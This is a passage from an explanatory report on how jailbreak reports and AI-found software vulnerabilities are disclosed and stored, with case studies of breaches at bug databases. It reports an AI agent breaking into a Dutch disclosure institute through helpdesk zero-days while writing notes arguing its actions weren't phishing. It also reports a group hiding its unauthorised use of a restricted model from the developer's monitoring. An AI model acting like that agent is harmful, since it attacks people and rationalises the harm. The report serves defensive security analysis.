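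### Sending one report to every affected developer

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that a researcher could fill in one form and send it to everyone concerned. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the researcher to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, since possessing the material can be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a report can have up to 30.

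The tool then produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so other software can interpret it. In the Brindle example, the file would have separate entries for the model's version, how the tester reached the model, and her description of the problem. A developer's tracker could put each entry in the right place without anyone retyping it. When a report names a model, the tool can also draw up a distribution list of developers, security bodies and incident databases.

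The researcher can choose among those recipients, or download the file and send it herself. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy. When the paper appeared, several organisations had committed to receiving FLARE-AI reports. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether people report more flaws or developers handle them faster.

The argument for wider sharing is strongest when a jailbreak has been shown to work on several models. If a tester tells only one company, users of the other models stay exposed, and that company has a commercial reason not to warn its rivals. Sending separate reports takes time, and some testers will stop after the first. Developers can also help each other with fixes, since one company's examples of a jailbreak may help train another's classifier.

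Sharing a report more widely also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, as in CERT/CC's example, sending it to 30 organisations instead of one would raise the chance of a leak from 0.1 percent to about 3 percent. Each organisation may also let dozens of people read the report, which would increase the risk further. Some possible recipients are public databases, so a tester with an unfixed jailbreak would need to check the distribution list carefully. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaws in one place would attract attackers. Not keeping a central copy removes that target, but every recipient still has to protect its own copy.

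Companies have other reasons to resist. A developer that advertises strong safeguards may not want its rivals to hold a list of the times those safeguards failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that written evidence of a known risk could later help someone suing the company for negligence, so the company has a reason not to acknowledge reports at all. Close cooperation between competitors can also raise antitrust problems, which the Frontier Model Forum says its legal arrangements deal with.

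Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who is submitting, grade each jailbreak on a common scale and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Later, it would help the tester publish, and it would release statistics on how long each fix took. The company with the most to lose from sharing a report would no longer decide whether to share it. But unlike FLARE-AI, the clearinghouse would hold the reports itself, so anyone who broke in could get jailbreaks for every major model at once.

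Developers could reduce this danger by sharing less of each report. A rival needs the method to reproduce a jailbreak, but it can try the method on its own test questions, so it does not need the dangerous answers that another model gave. The report can also go to fewer developers if someone first checks which models the jailbreak affects. An independent tester may not be able to check this safely, because trying to get harmful answers from a model can break its developer's usage rules, and companies' legal protections for security research may not cover jailbreaks.

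## Bugs that AI models find in other people's software

AI developers also use their models to search other people's software for vulnerabilities. Until a developer reports its findings to the maintainers, it holds instructions for attacking software it doesn't control. It may hold thousands of these at once.

### How a finding reaches a maintainer

By May 2026 Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that Mythos found in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers had patched it before Anthropic described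 it.

Anthropic first lists every suspected flaw as a candidate. It may pass the candidate to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes the report for the maintainers. Or Anthropic may send the candidate to the maintainers without this outside check, as some of them have asked. Anthropic counts a report as acknowledged when the maintainers reply, and a bug as patched when they release a fix.

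Anthropic gave the counts below for November 2, 2026. The right-hand column follows from its description of the process.

| Stage | Findings | Who has the details |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Anthropic |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | Anthropic and the firm |
| Judged valid by the firm | 6,009 | Anthropic and the firm |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Anthropic, the firm and the maintainers |
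| Reported directly | 3,225 | Anthropic and the maintainers |
| Acknowledged (either route) | 3,635 | The same people as before |
| Known to be patched (either route) | 629 | Also anyone who works out what the patch changed |

The two kinds of report total 5,087, and Anthropic sent 63 percent of them without going through the outside firms. This appears to conflict with its disclosure policy, under which a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding before it goes out. Anthropic's staff may check the reports it sends directly, but in May the company described the 1,129 it had sent that way by then as unvetted.

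### Confirmed bugs that no maintainer has heard about

The outside firms had judged 6,009 findings valid by November, but only 1,862 had gone to a maintainer by that route. Some of the other 4,147 may not need reporting, because the firms count a bug as valid even if somebody else has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. But Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many real bugs that they have not had the capacity to report.

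Anthropic had the same backlog in May, when it published separate figures for the most serious bugs. It estimated that it had reported 530 bugs of high or critical severity and had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. An attacker who independently found one of those 827 could have exploited it before the software's maintainers knew about it.

Anthropic could send all its queued reports at once, but several maintainers have told it they are badly overstretched, and some have asked it to slow down. Its policy is to agree on a pace with a project before sending a large batch. This seems reasonable for minor bugs, since an unread report in a volunteer's inbox doesn't get the bug fixed sooner and could leak from there. The policy is harder to defend for critical flaws, which maintainers might prioritize if they knew about them. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average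 to patch a serious bug that Mythos has found.

The queue has grown since then. On May 22, the dashboard's first counts were 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 known patches, according to a post on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026). Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 bugs a day, while its models added about 91 candidates a day. The November count leaves out duplicates that Anthropic had since discovered, so Anthropic was reporting somewhat faster than this, but still far too slowly to keep up with the new candidates.

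Patrick Garrity of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck estimated in June that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear at the original pace. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that other researchers with AI tools would probably find many of the same bugs in the meantime, and that attackers might too.

### Why 4,458 is only a rough count of live secrets

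Anthropic has reported 5,087 bugs and knows of patches for 629, which leaves 4,458 that it does not know to be fixed. The same calculation for May 22 gives 1,499, so the number roughly tripled in less than six months. Not all of these bugs are necessarily still secret and exploitable.

Some of the reports are wrong. About 190 of the 3,225 direct reports would be false if they were as accurate as the ones the firms reviewed, and about 1,600 would be false if only half were accurate. The firms' rate may not apply to the direct reports, because Anthropic prioritises serious findings for review. Accuracy was much lower for curl, a widely used download tool led by Daniel Stenberg. According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Mythos reported five findings in curl, of which one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.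 Five findings in one carefully maintained project are too few to estimate the accuracy of the whole collection.

Other reports describe real bugs that the maintainers will not fix, perhaps because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code. These reports can stay in the total indefinitely, although most would probably be of little use to someone who stole them.

Anthropic also misses some patches because maintainers sometimes release a fix without an advisory, so it uses Claude to search for unannounced fixes. In late summer 2026, Garrity found that the dashboard listed 421 patched bugs while Anthropic's public ledger marked only 202 as fixed. He suspected that the ledger was partly AI-generated and poorly reviewed. Outsiders can't easily check which number was right, because most of the ledger consists of hash commitments, short published fingerprints that hide a bug's details until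 Anthropic reveals them.

Some of the bugs may no longer be secret. Garrity counted 18 for which maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic reported them. In its glossary, Anthropic counts a bug as patched only if the fix comes after the report, so bugs fixed earlier could still be among the 4,458. Anthropic may also publish a bug's details when its deadline passes, even if nobody has fixed it.

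The figure of 4,458 is therefore too high as a count of reported bugs that are still secret and unfixed. But it is far below the number of items a thief could find useful, because it leaves out the confirmed bugs waiting in the queue, about 28,000 candidates that Anthropic has neither sent to a firm nor reported, and the 629 patched bugs, which still work against anyone who has not installed the update.

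A thief would have trouble telling which of these findings were worth using, because Claude tends to rate bugs as more severe than maintainers do. Of the bugs that both had rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3 percent those ratings. The firms' assessments would be a better guide, so the reviewed findings are probably the most valuable part of the collection.

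### Who can read the findings

The readers fall into three groups (Anthropic's staff, the six firms and the maintainers), and the damage from a leak would depend heavily on which group it came from. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, about 7.5 each on average. If each project had the one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking that CERT/CC uses in its example, there would be about a 49 percent chance that at least one would leak. But a break-in at a typical project would expose only the few reports about its own code.

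If Anthropic divided its reviews evenly among the review firms, each has handled about 1,060 findings from many projects, nearly all of them confirmed as real. Anthropic's own list includes all the findings, so a thief who copied it would not need to break in anywhere else.

Neither Anthropic's disclosure policy nor its explanation of the dashboard specifies which employees can open a finding, how the firms must store their copies or when they must delete them. The contracts with the firms may well cover these points.

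Under the policy that takes effect in January 2027, Anthropic will aim to pass a report to an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC if the maintainer does not respond within 15 days, so one more party may have access to it. In November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 reports. Some of those were only days old, but a coordinator could still end up holding a large collection.

### How OpenAI handles the reports it sends out

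OpenAI's policy on bugs in other people's software describes more of the internal handling than Anthropic's does. A security engineer checks every report for accuracy and tries to make sure others can reproduce the problem. If an engineer found the bug, a second engineer checks the report. A security programme manager then coordinates the disclosure, keeps the records and deals with the vendor.

OpenAI handles its disclosure messages through a dedicated mailing list and promises to restrict which employees can read it. It does not say how many people are on the list or how it chooses them. Restricting the list is a sensible control, but in a break-in like Hacktron's, an intruder who took over a subscriber's account could still read the messages.

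A member of OpenAI's disclosure team checks whether the company itself uses the affected software. If it does, they bring in the relevant teams, so more employees may learn of the bug. OpenAI can then protect its own systems before other users know there is a problem. Any company that finds a bug in software it uses has this advantage, and it would be strange to leave its own servers exposed, but OpenAI's advantage grows as its models find more bugs.

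OpenAI prefers to send reports to a vendor's security address or through GitHub's private reporting feature. It generally avoids bug bounty programmes, which often has the side effect of keeping a copy off a bounty platform. It reserves the right to share a report with government agencies and other coordinating bodies, in the United States and elsewhere, without the vendor's consent. By default, OpenAI sets no publication date, saying that its models may find more complicated bugs that take longer to fix. A report may therefore remain in all these places for a long time.

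Google has a similar programme called Big Sleep. Google DeepMind built this bug-finding AI system with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of naming the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details secret. The trial also covered Big Sleep. Anthropic reveals less at that stage. It lists a reported bug's severity in its ledger but withholds the project's name until the disclosure period ends.

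### What Glasswing partners may tell other people

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan, to secure their own systems. Within a month these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were of high or critical severity. The dashboard excludes all of these bugs because it covers only Anthropic's own scans of open-source software.

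At first, partners had to keep their findings confidential, though news reports disagree about how strictly. Quartz reported that findings had to stay inside the programme, which might have let partners warn one another. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes partners keeping findings within their own organisations and reporting them to Anthropic. If that is right, Anthropic's staff could also read about unfixed flaws in its partners' private code. Partners could evidently discuss some fixed bugs, since Mozilla announced in April that it had patched 271 flaws in Firefox with the model's help.

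According to Anthropic, the partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and thought attackers might target them if their involvement became public. The second worry makes sense, because any company known to be scanning its code with Mythos probably has newly found flaws it has not fixed yet.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected that the agreement stopped partners from warning others. In a letter included in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), he argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller hospitals that run similar software. He accepted that somebody would need to vet the recipients, and he wanted OpenAI to allow the same sharing in its own restricted cyber programme.

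Anthropic announced looser terms on May 18, the same day Gottheimer's office published a statement crediting him with the change. His letter may have helped, but Quartz, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic had started sending partners the new terms the week before. Partners may now say that they belong to the programme, and may share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* lists the permitted recipients as security teams at other companies, government agencies, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. Partners must still allow time for a patch and leave out details that would help an attacker.

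The case for the change is stronger when the bug is in widely shared code. If Mythos finds a flaw in a program that a bank wrote for itself, the bank has good reason to keep quiet, and other banks gain little from hearing about it. But when thousands of companies use a library, its maintainers have to know about a flaw before anyone can fix it properly. A confidentiality rule that stopped a partner from telling them would have been indefensible, and the new terms at least make clear that partners may do so.

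Warning other users before a patch exists is more difficult. A small hospital might be able to disconnect the vulnerable machine or block certain traffic, but only if it knows which product is affected and roughly how the attack works. An attacker who saw the warning would learn the same things. Gottheimer wanted sharing among trusted organisations, where this risk is smaller. Anthropic's terms also permit publication and leave each partner to judge when it is safe. By then, findings were already reaching community and regional banks without access to Mythos, according to Quartz.

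Critics also objected to Anthropic choosing who learned of the bugs first. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued in April that a private company was deciding alone which critical systems to defend and which had to wait. They thought early access for the largest software vendors was sensible but wanted specialists in areas such as medical devices and industrial control systems to have it too. The Next Web similarly points out that although the May change let partners pass on warnings, the partners still had the model and everyone else depended on what they chose to share.

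Much of what Schneier and Lie asked for would not expose anybody's unpatched flaws. For example, they wanted to know how often Mythos raised false alarms, and Anthropic later published figures on this without naming the bugs. But giving the model to more organisations does increase the number of people who can see unpatched flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, but the announcement does not describe them.

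### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On April 21, two weeks after Glasswing launched, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises the report. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They worked out where to find Mythos by using information leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training company. On April 23, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026) that the group reportedly still had access.

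Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. It had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

These accounts describe the group using the model. None suggests that the group saw stored bug reports, whether Anthropic's or a partner's, and none identifies the contractor as one of the six firms that review bugs. But Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so outsiders can't tell what else the vendor's environment contained.

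The group could also have used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group had asked only for simple things such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. Bloomberg's source showed reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access, but much weaker evidence that it had not looked for vulnerabilities during the two weeks. Anthropic's records of the requests, if it kept them, would show whether the group had done so.

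There was a second report of unauthorised access in June. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. This suspicion was reportedly part of the reason for the export controls that followed the Fable 5 jailbreak. The claim remains unconfirmed. The article does not identify the group or explain how it got in, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

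Access to the model also matters, because someone who runs Mythos on the same open-source code may find some of the same bugs without stealing a report from Anthropic or the maintainers. A stolen report would still save them a lot of work, since they would otherwise have to separate real flaws from false ones, which is the slow part of Anthropic's own process. But they would need only one usable flaw to attack someone, far fewer than the thousands Anthropic is trying to get fixed.

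David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, and that a leak was bound to happen. He also said China must already have the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the forum group had gained access.

Other models may eventually find the same bugs. Schneier and Lie write that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. Aisle knew which examples to try, so its task was easier than finding the bugs in the first place. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. If so, attackers could find many of the bugs that are still unpatched in 2027, even if no one leaks a report.

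## Break-ins and insider theft at bug databases

Outsiders have broken into systems that held lists of unpatched bugs at Microsoft, Mozilla, the network equipment company F5 and a Dutch disclosure institute. Google and HackerOne each exposed reports by mistake, and a HackerOne employee later took reports for personal profit. Microsoft and Google now build AI models too, but as far as is publicly known, all seven cases involved bugs in ordinary software and equipment.

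### Microsoft's database and Mozilla's Bugzilla

In early 2013 Microsoft discovered that a hacking group had broken into the internal database where it tracked unfixed bugs in its own products, including Windows. The public learned of this in October 2017, when Reuters published the accounts of five former employees. The same group had attacked Apple, Facebook and Twitter by using a flaw in Java to infect employees' Macs and then moving into the companies' networks.

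Microsoft announced part of this in February 2013, when it said that malicious software had infected a small number of its computers, including some in its Mac business unit, and that it had no evidence of any effect on customer data. The announcement did not mention the bug database. The statement about customer data may have been accurate, since bug reports aren't customer data, but the stolen reports still put customers at risk.

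Three of the former employees told Reuters that the database had been poorly protected, with little more than a password needed to open it. After the break-in, Microsoft separated it from the corporate network and required a second form of authentication. Reuters did not say how many reports the intruders read or how long they had access. The former employees thought Microsoft had probably fixed the bugs within months.

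Microsoft also examined break-ins at other organisations around that time and found no evidence that the attackers had used bugs from the stolen reports. Three of the former employees thought the study had too little data to support a conclusion. It relied on automatic crash reports from Microsoft's software, and a well-made attack usually doesn't cause a crash. The organisations that a spy would most want to attack are also among the least likely to send crash reports to Microsoft.

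On September 4, 2015, Mozilla announced that an intruder had broken into its bug tracker, Bugzilla. Most of Bugzilla is public, but only a trusted group can open reports of unfixed security bugs in the Firefox browser. The intruder logged in as a member of that group. Mozilla's investigation suggested that the member had used the same password on another website and that a data breach there had exposed it.

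Mozilla confirmed that the intruder had access from September 2014, and Mozilla saw signs that the access might have started a year earlier. The intruder opened 185 private entries. Mozilla had hidden 110 of them for reasons other than security, and another 22 described minor security problems. The remaining 53 described severe vulnerabilities, but Mozilla had already released fixes for 43 of those when the intruder read about them.

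That left 10 severe bugs that the intruder could have used against fully updated browsers. Mozilla fixed two of them within a week of the intruder reading them and five more within 36 days. The last three took 131, 157 and 335 days. Even if the other seven took the full 7 or 36 days, those three would account for 76 percent of the total time between the intruder reading the bugs and Mozilla fixing them.

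However, Mozilla fixed the bug that the intruder is known to have used relatively quickly. In early August 2015, somebody planted an attack in an advertisement on a Russian news site. The attack searched the computers of visitors using Firefox for sensitive files and sent those files to a server apparently in Ukraine. Mozilla patched the bug on August 6 and believed the attacker had learned of it from Bugzilla. It had no data indicating that anyone had used the other nine bugs, and a Firefox release on August 27 fixed the last of them.

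Mozilla closed the account. It also made everyone with access to sensitive reports change their password and use a second login factor, which makes another break-in less likely. It then reduced the number of people with this access and limited what each of them could do, so a future intruder would have fewer accounts to try and less to read.

Mozilla lost relatively little because it could fix its own bugs. It had already fixed 81 percent of the severe bugs the intruder read about. By contrast, Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12 percent of the bugs it had reported to open-source projects by November 2026, although that count is rough. Unlike Mozilla, a developer that depends on volunteers to release fixes can't reduce its exposure just by working faster.

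### The theft of source code and bug details from F5

F5 makes BIG-IP, equipment that many large companies and government agencies use to direct and filter network traffic. On August 9, 2025, F5 learned that a state-backed group had broken into its systems. It told investors on October 15 that the intruders had long-term access and had downloaded files from the BIG-IP development environment and the platforms where engineers share technical knowledge.

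Some of those files contained BIG-IP source code, and some contained information about vulnerabilities that F5 had not yet disclosed. Stealing both is worse than stealing either alone, because a report identifies the faulty function and the source code lets an attacker study everything around it, including other places where the programmers might have made the same mistake.

F5 said that none of the undisclosed vulnerabilities it knew of were critical or would let an attacker run code remotely, and that it was unaware of anyone exploiting them. Two outside security firms reviewed its code and build systems and found no sign that the intruders had altered the software. Some of the stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment, which could help an attacker pick targets among them.

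F5 has not published how the intruders got in or exactly how long they stayed. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the investigation, reported that they entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. If that is right, they could have read new bug reports as engineers wrote them for more than a year and a half. Continued access lets a thief learn of new bugs as engineers fix the old ones, whereas a single copy of a bug tracker becomes less useful with each fix.

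F5's customers learned of the theft 67 days after the company did. US rules normally require a publicly traded company to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The Justice Department can allow a delay when disclosure would endanger national security or public safety, and it allowed one for F5 in September.

The delay let F5 release patches on the day it announced the break-in, so customers could act as soon as they learned of the danger. The quarterly release covered 44 vulnerabilities, including bugs the intruders had read about. An earlier announcement would have revealed to other attackers that BIG-IP had unpatched bugs and that someone had a list of them. But the intruders already had that list, and for more than two months customers had no particular reason to watch their BIG-IP equipment more closely or restrict access to it. F5 could have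 advised them to do so without describing any of the bugs.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, treated the theft as an emergency and gave federal agencies until October 22 to update F5's main products. F5 said it had replaced its credentials, strengthened access controls and monitoring, and hardened its software development environment. It did not describe any change to how it stores reports of unfixed bugs.

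### The attack on the Dutch disclosure institute

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a mostly volunteer group that looks for new bugs and reports them to vendors. It also scans the internet for systems with known bugs and warns their owners. On September 21, 2026, an attacker broke in through Zammad, the open-source helpdesk program DIVD used to handle messages.

Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* describes two flaws in Zammad for which no patch existed. The first let someone without an account run code on the server, and the second then gave that person full control of the machine. DIVD, the non-profit, said the attackers went on to reach other services and copy data. Attackers could not exploit the first flaw in Zammad 7, so upgrading beforehand would have blocked this route into the server.

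DIVD concluded that an AI agent had carried out the attack, because the steps followed one another almost instantly and were often sloppy. The agent spoiled one of its attempts to intercept traffic because it was guessing passwords at the same time. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attackers' scripts also contained notes in which the agent justified its actions and argued that they weren't really phishing. DIVD said these notes made its investigation easier.

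DIVD probably noticed the break-in on September 22, the start date in the case list of DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident response team. Infosecurity Magazine gives September 24, but that is when the team published its first post about the break-in. The attackers probably had about a day or less before DIVD began to respond, far less time than the intruders had at Mozilla or F5.

An AI agent can enter commands much faster than a human attacker. *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (Lahousse, 2026) reports measurements from other attacks by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds with human attackers to 1.4 seconds when an agent took over. If those gaps were typical throughout, a person would enter about 150 commands an hour and an agent about 2,570. In the hour an owner might take to read an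 alert, an agent could therefore enter roughly as many commands as a person would in 17 hours.

DIVD said that its staff's response and network segmentation, which puts barriers between parts of a network, had stopped the attackers from going deeper. But at the end of September it said it would still "assume breach" wherever it couldn't prove otherwise. By October 1 it had confirmed that volunteers' email addresses, and possibly their contact details, had been exposed, but it had not said whether the attackers had read any bug reports.

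According to its case list, DIVD had nine open cases about vulnerabilities when the attack began, six of them involving solar power equipment or electric car chargers. The oldest, covering 17 vulnerabilities in one company's devices, had been open for more than two years. DIVD had closed another case, about six vulnerabilities in solar equipment, only in July, after 841 days. An open case isn't necessarily secret or unfixed, and DIVD publishes the case titles itself.

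Unlike an ordinary bug tracker, an organisation like DIVD can also hold lists of vulnerable internet addresses. It notified the owners of 4,033 such addresses in 2026 and of more than 500,000 in 2024. If it keeps these lists, a thief could use them to find systems to attack without scanning for them. The published figures don't show how long DIVD keeps such lists or whether the attackers could have reached any.

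The investigation also gave DIVD two more unpatched vulnerabilities to handle. DIVD told Zammad's maker about them, started warning the owners of exposed installations, and advised everyone to move to version 7 or take the program offline. Version 7 still contained the second flaw, so DIVD published this advice before complete fixes existed. That was reasonable because attackers were already using the flaws, and secrecy would mainly have kept the information from the people who needed it to defend themselves.

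According to Lahousse, DIVD said in November that the attack software was ARTEX, but this does little to identify the attacker. On November 23, the Shadowserver Foundation counted about 4,200 publicly reachable installations of 15 such programs, and ARTEX usually made up around 70 percent of those it found. Microsoft says state-backed groups also use ARTEX. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says these tools make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but usually exploit known weaknesses.

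In another campaign that Lahousse describes, an attacker's agent tried to break into 19,979 installations of a data analysis program and took full control of 1,093. According to the attacker's own records, using the AI model cost about $27. A small project with reports of a few unpatched AI-found bugs might once have been too minor to attack individually, but at that price an attacker can try thousands of projects and see what reports they hold.

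### Mistakes that exposed reports at Google and HackerOne

Google and HackerOne both exposed private reports in ways that required no stolen password. In both cases, a researcher found the problem and told the company.

In 2017 Alex Birsan, a security researcher, examined the Google Issue Tracker, which Google employees call Buganizer. Outsiders can use it to report problems with some Google products, but they can normally see very few of its entries. Birsan estimated from the numbering of entries that Google was adding 2,000 to 3,000 an hour during working hours.

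He found three flaws. The first gave him an account with a Google company email address, but not access to the corporate network. The second let him follow some private entries and receive their updates, but those he saw were mostly about translation. The third was much more serious, because one function returned the full contents of an entry without checking whether the user had permission to read it. It could return several entries at once, including vulnerability reports.

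Birsan said he opened only a few entries to confirm the problem. Google disabled the faulty function about an hour after he reported it, and paid him roughly $15,600 for the three flaws. Neither Birsan nor Google disclosed how long the flaw had existed. Google said it had fixed the flaws he found and related ones, but it didn't disclose how many reports other people might have read.

Birsan had expected a flaw that exposed every other flaw to be the most valuable one he could find at Google. He changed his mind when he saw how fast the company worked, and wrote that it neutralised dangerous vulnerabilities within an hour anyway. His experience supports this for Google's web services, but it is a broad claim to base on a few reports. The argument would be weaker for software that users have to update themselves.

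In November 2019, a HackerOne security analyst was trying to reproduce a problem that a researcher had reported, and pasted a command into a reply. The command included, by mistake, the analyst's session cookie, which a website uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. The researcher used the cookie to access HackerOne as the analyst and could then read reports belonging to several of its customers.

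The researcher told HackerOne what had happened, and the company cancelled the session about two hours later. It was a Sunday, when fewer people were watching for reports. HackerOne said the incident had affected less than 5 percent of its customers' programmes and that it had contacted those customers within a day. It didn't publish how many reports he opened or how many of them described unfixed bugs. HackerOne asked him why he had opened so many pages when a few would have proved the point, and he replied that he wanted to show the impact.

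HackerOne paid him $20,000. It also tied each session to the internet address where it began, so a copied cookie wouldn't work from another one. A second login factor wouldn't have helped, because the website accepted the cookie as proof that the analyst had already passed every check.

In both cases, the researcher's honesty limited the damage more than any security control did. Someone with worse intentions could have read the same reports and said nothing. Google and HackerOne might have found the access in their logs, but only if they had a reason to look.

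### An employee who submitted other people's reports

HackerOne's next case involved someone with authorized access. On June 22, 2022, a customer asked HackerOne to investigate a threatening message in which a person using the name "rzlr" had reported a vulnerability outside HackerOne's platform. The bug was suspiciously similar to one a researcher had already submitted through HackerOne.

Companies often get duplicate bug reports, so the similarity between these reports did not prove theft. HackerOne checked its access records and found that only one employee had opened every report that customers suspected had been copied. It also traced the bounty payments to an account that benefited this employee, and found network records linking the false account to the employee's real one.

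The employee had joined on April 4 and had access until June 23. In that time, the employee contacted seven customers and collected bounties in a few cases. HackerOne cut off the employee's access and locked the company laptop within a day of the customer's complaint, and dismissed the employee a week later.

HackerOne did not publish how many of the reports described unfixed bugs, but the scheme would have worked best with those, because a company is unlikely to pay for a report of a bug it has already fixed. The employee sold the information to the companies that could fix the bugs, so they lost money without becoming much easier to attack. Someone who sold the same reports to criminals would have done far more harm and would have had no reason to contact the companies.

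HackerOne promised better logging and monitoring, more people working on insider threats, and more careful screening of employees. Its existing records had let it identify the thief quickly after the customer complained, but it hadn't used them to detect the thefts during the previous 11 weeks. An employee who handles incoming reports has to read many of them, so reading a few extra looks like normal work.

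Anthropic can decide which of its employees may open a report, but it depends on HackerOne to restrict and monitor HackerOne's own staff. OpenAI depends on Bugcrowd in the same way. The two HackerOne cases do not show that the company's current controls are inadequate, since it has had several years to improve them.

An earlier case at DIVD shows how hard it can be to determine afterwards whether an insider misused information. When police arrested one of its volunteers as a suspect in a data theft case, DIVD (2023) hired the security firm Fox-IT to examine its systems and find out whether he had broken DIVD's code of conduct or misused its information in the crimes he was accused of.

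Fox-IT found no traces that made a breach of the code likely, but it found suspicious activity under the volunteer's account, including changes to file dates. Investigators use those dates to work out who did what and when, so the changes weaken the evidence for any conclusion, including that the code was not breached. Logs would be more reliable if they were stored where the person whose activity they record could not edit them.

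### Which controls would have helped

The table compares the seven cases. The last column is a judgement based on how the reports were exposed, since nobody can be sure what would have stopped a determined intruder.

| Case | Cause | Unfixed bugs exposed | Known use | Control that would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2013 | Intruders moved from infected computers to the database | Some; number unpublished | None found, on limited evidence | A second login factor and a separate network |
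| Mozilla, disclosed 2015 | Reused password | 10 severe | One, in an attack on Firefox users | A second login factor |
| F5, disclosed 2025 | Long intrusion into development systems | Some; F5 said none critical | None known to F5 | Separate storage for bug details, and alerts on large downloads |
| DIVD, 2026 | Two unpatched flaws in helpdesk software | Not stated by October 1 | None reported | Version 7 of the helpdesk software, and stronger separation of the helpdesk from other services |
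| Google, 2017 | Missing permission check | Possibly many; the researcher opened a few entries | None reported | A permission check in every function that returns an entry |
| HackerOne, 2019 | Analyst pasted a session cookie into a reply | Unpublished | None reported | Sessions that work only from the original device or address |
| HackerOne, 2022 | Dishonest employee | Unpublished | Repeat submissions to customers for bounties | Alerts when staff open reports they have no work reason to read |

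A second login factor would probably have stopped the intruder at Mozilla. It might have stopped the one at Microsoft, although someone who already controls an employee's computer can sometimes wait for the employee to log in. It would have made no difference in the Google case or either HackerOne case. It also would not have kept the attacker out of DIVD's helpdesk, because Zammad's first flaw did not require a login.

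Limits on how much each account can read would have helped more often. If the Bugzilla account that the intruder used had been limited to reports about one part of Firefox, the intruder would still have got in, but fewer of the 53 severe bugs would have been exposed. Such limits would also have reduced what HackerOne's analyst exposed in 2019 and what its employee could copy in 2022. They would not have helped at Google, where the faulty function ignored the permissions Google had set.

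Restricting access to a bug tracker also doesn't protect copies held elsewhere. The Hacktron researchers' entry into OpenAI staff accounts had already raised this risk. DIVD's attackers got in through a helpdesk, and F5's found bug information among ordinary development files and shared technical notes. A report's protection therefore depends on the least secure system that holds a copy.

Fast repair limited the damage however the reports were exposed. Mozilla's intruder found only 10 severe unfixed bugs among 185 entries mainly because bugs were fixed quickly, and Birsan thought his own discovery less valuable than it looked for the same reason. Developers can seldom rely on fast repair for jailbreaks or for bugs in other people's software, so they must depend more on access limits and early detection in those cases.

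### Why there is no known theft from an AI developer

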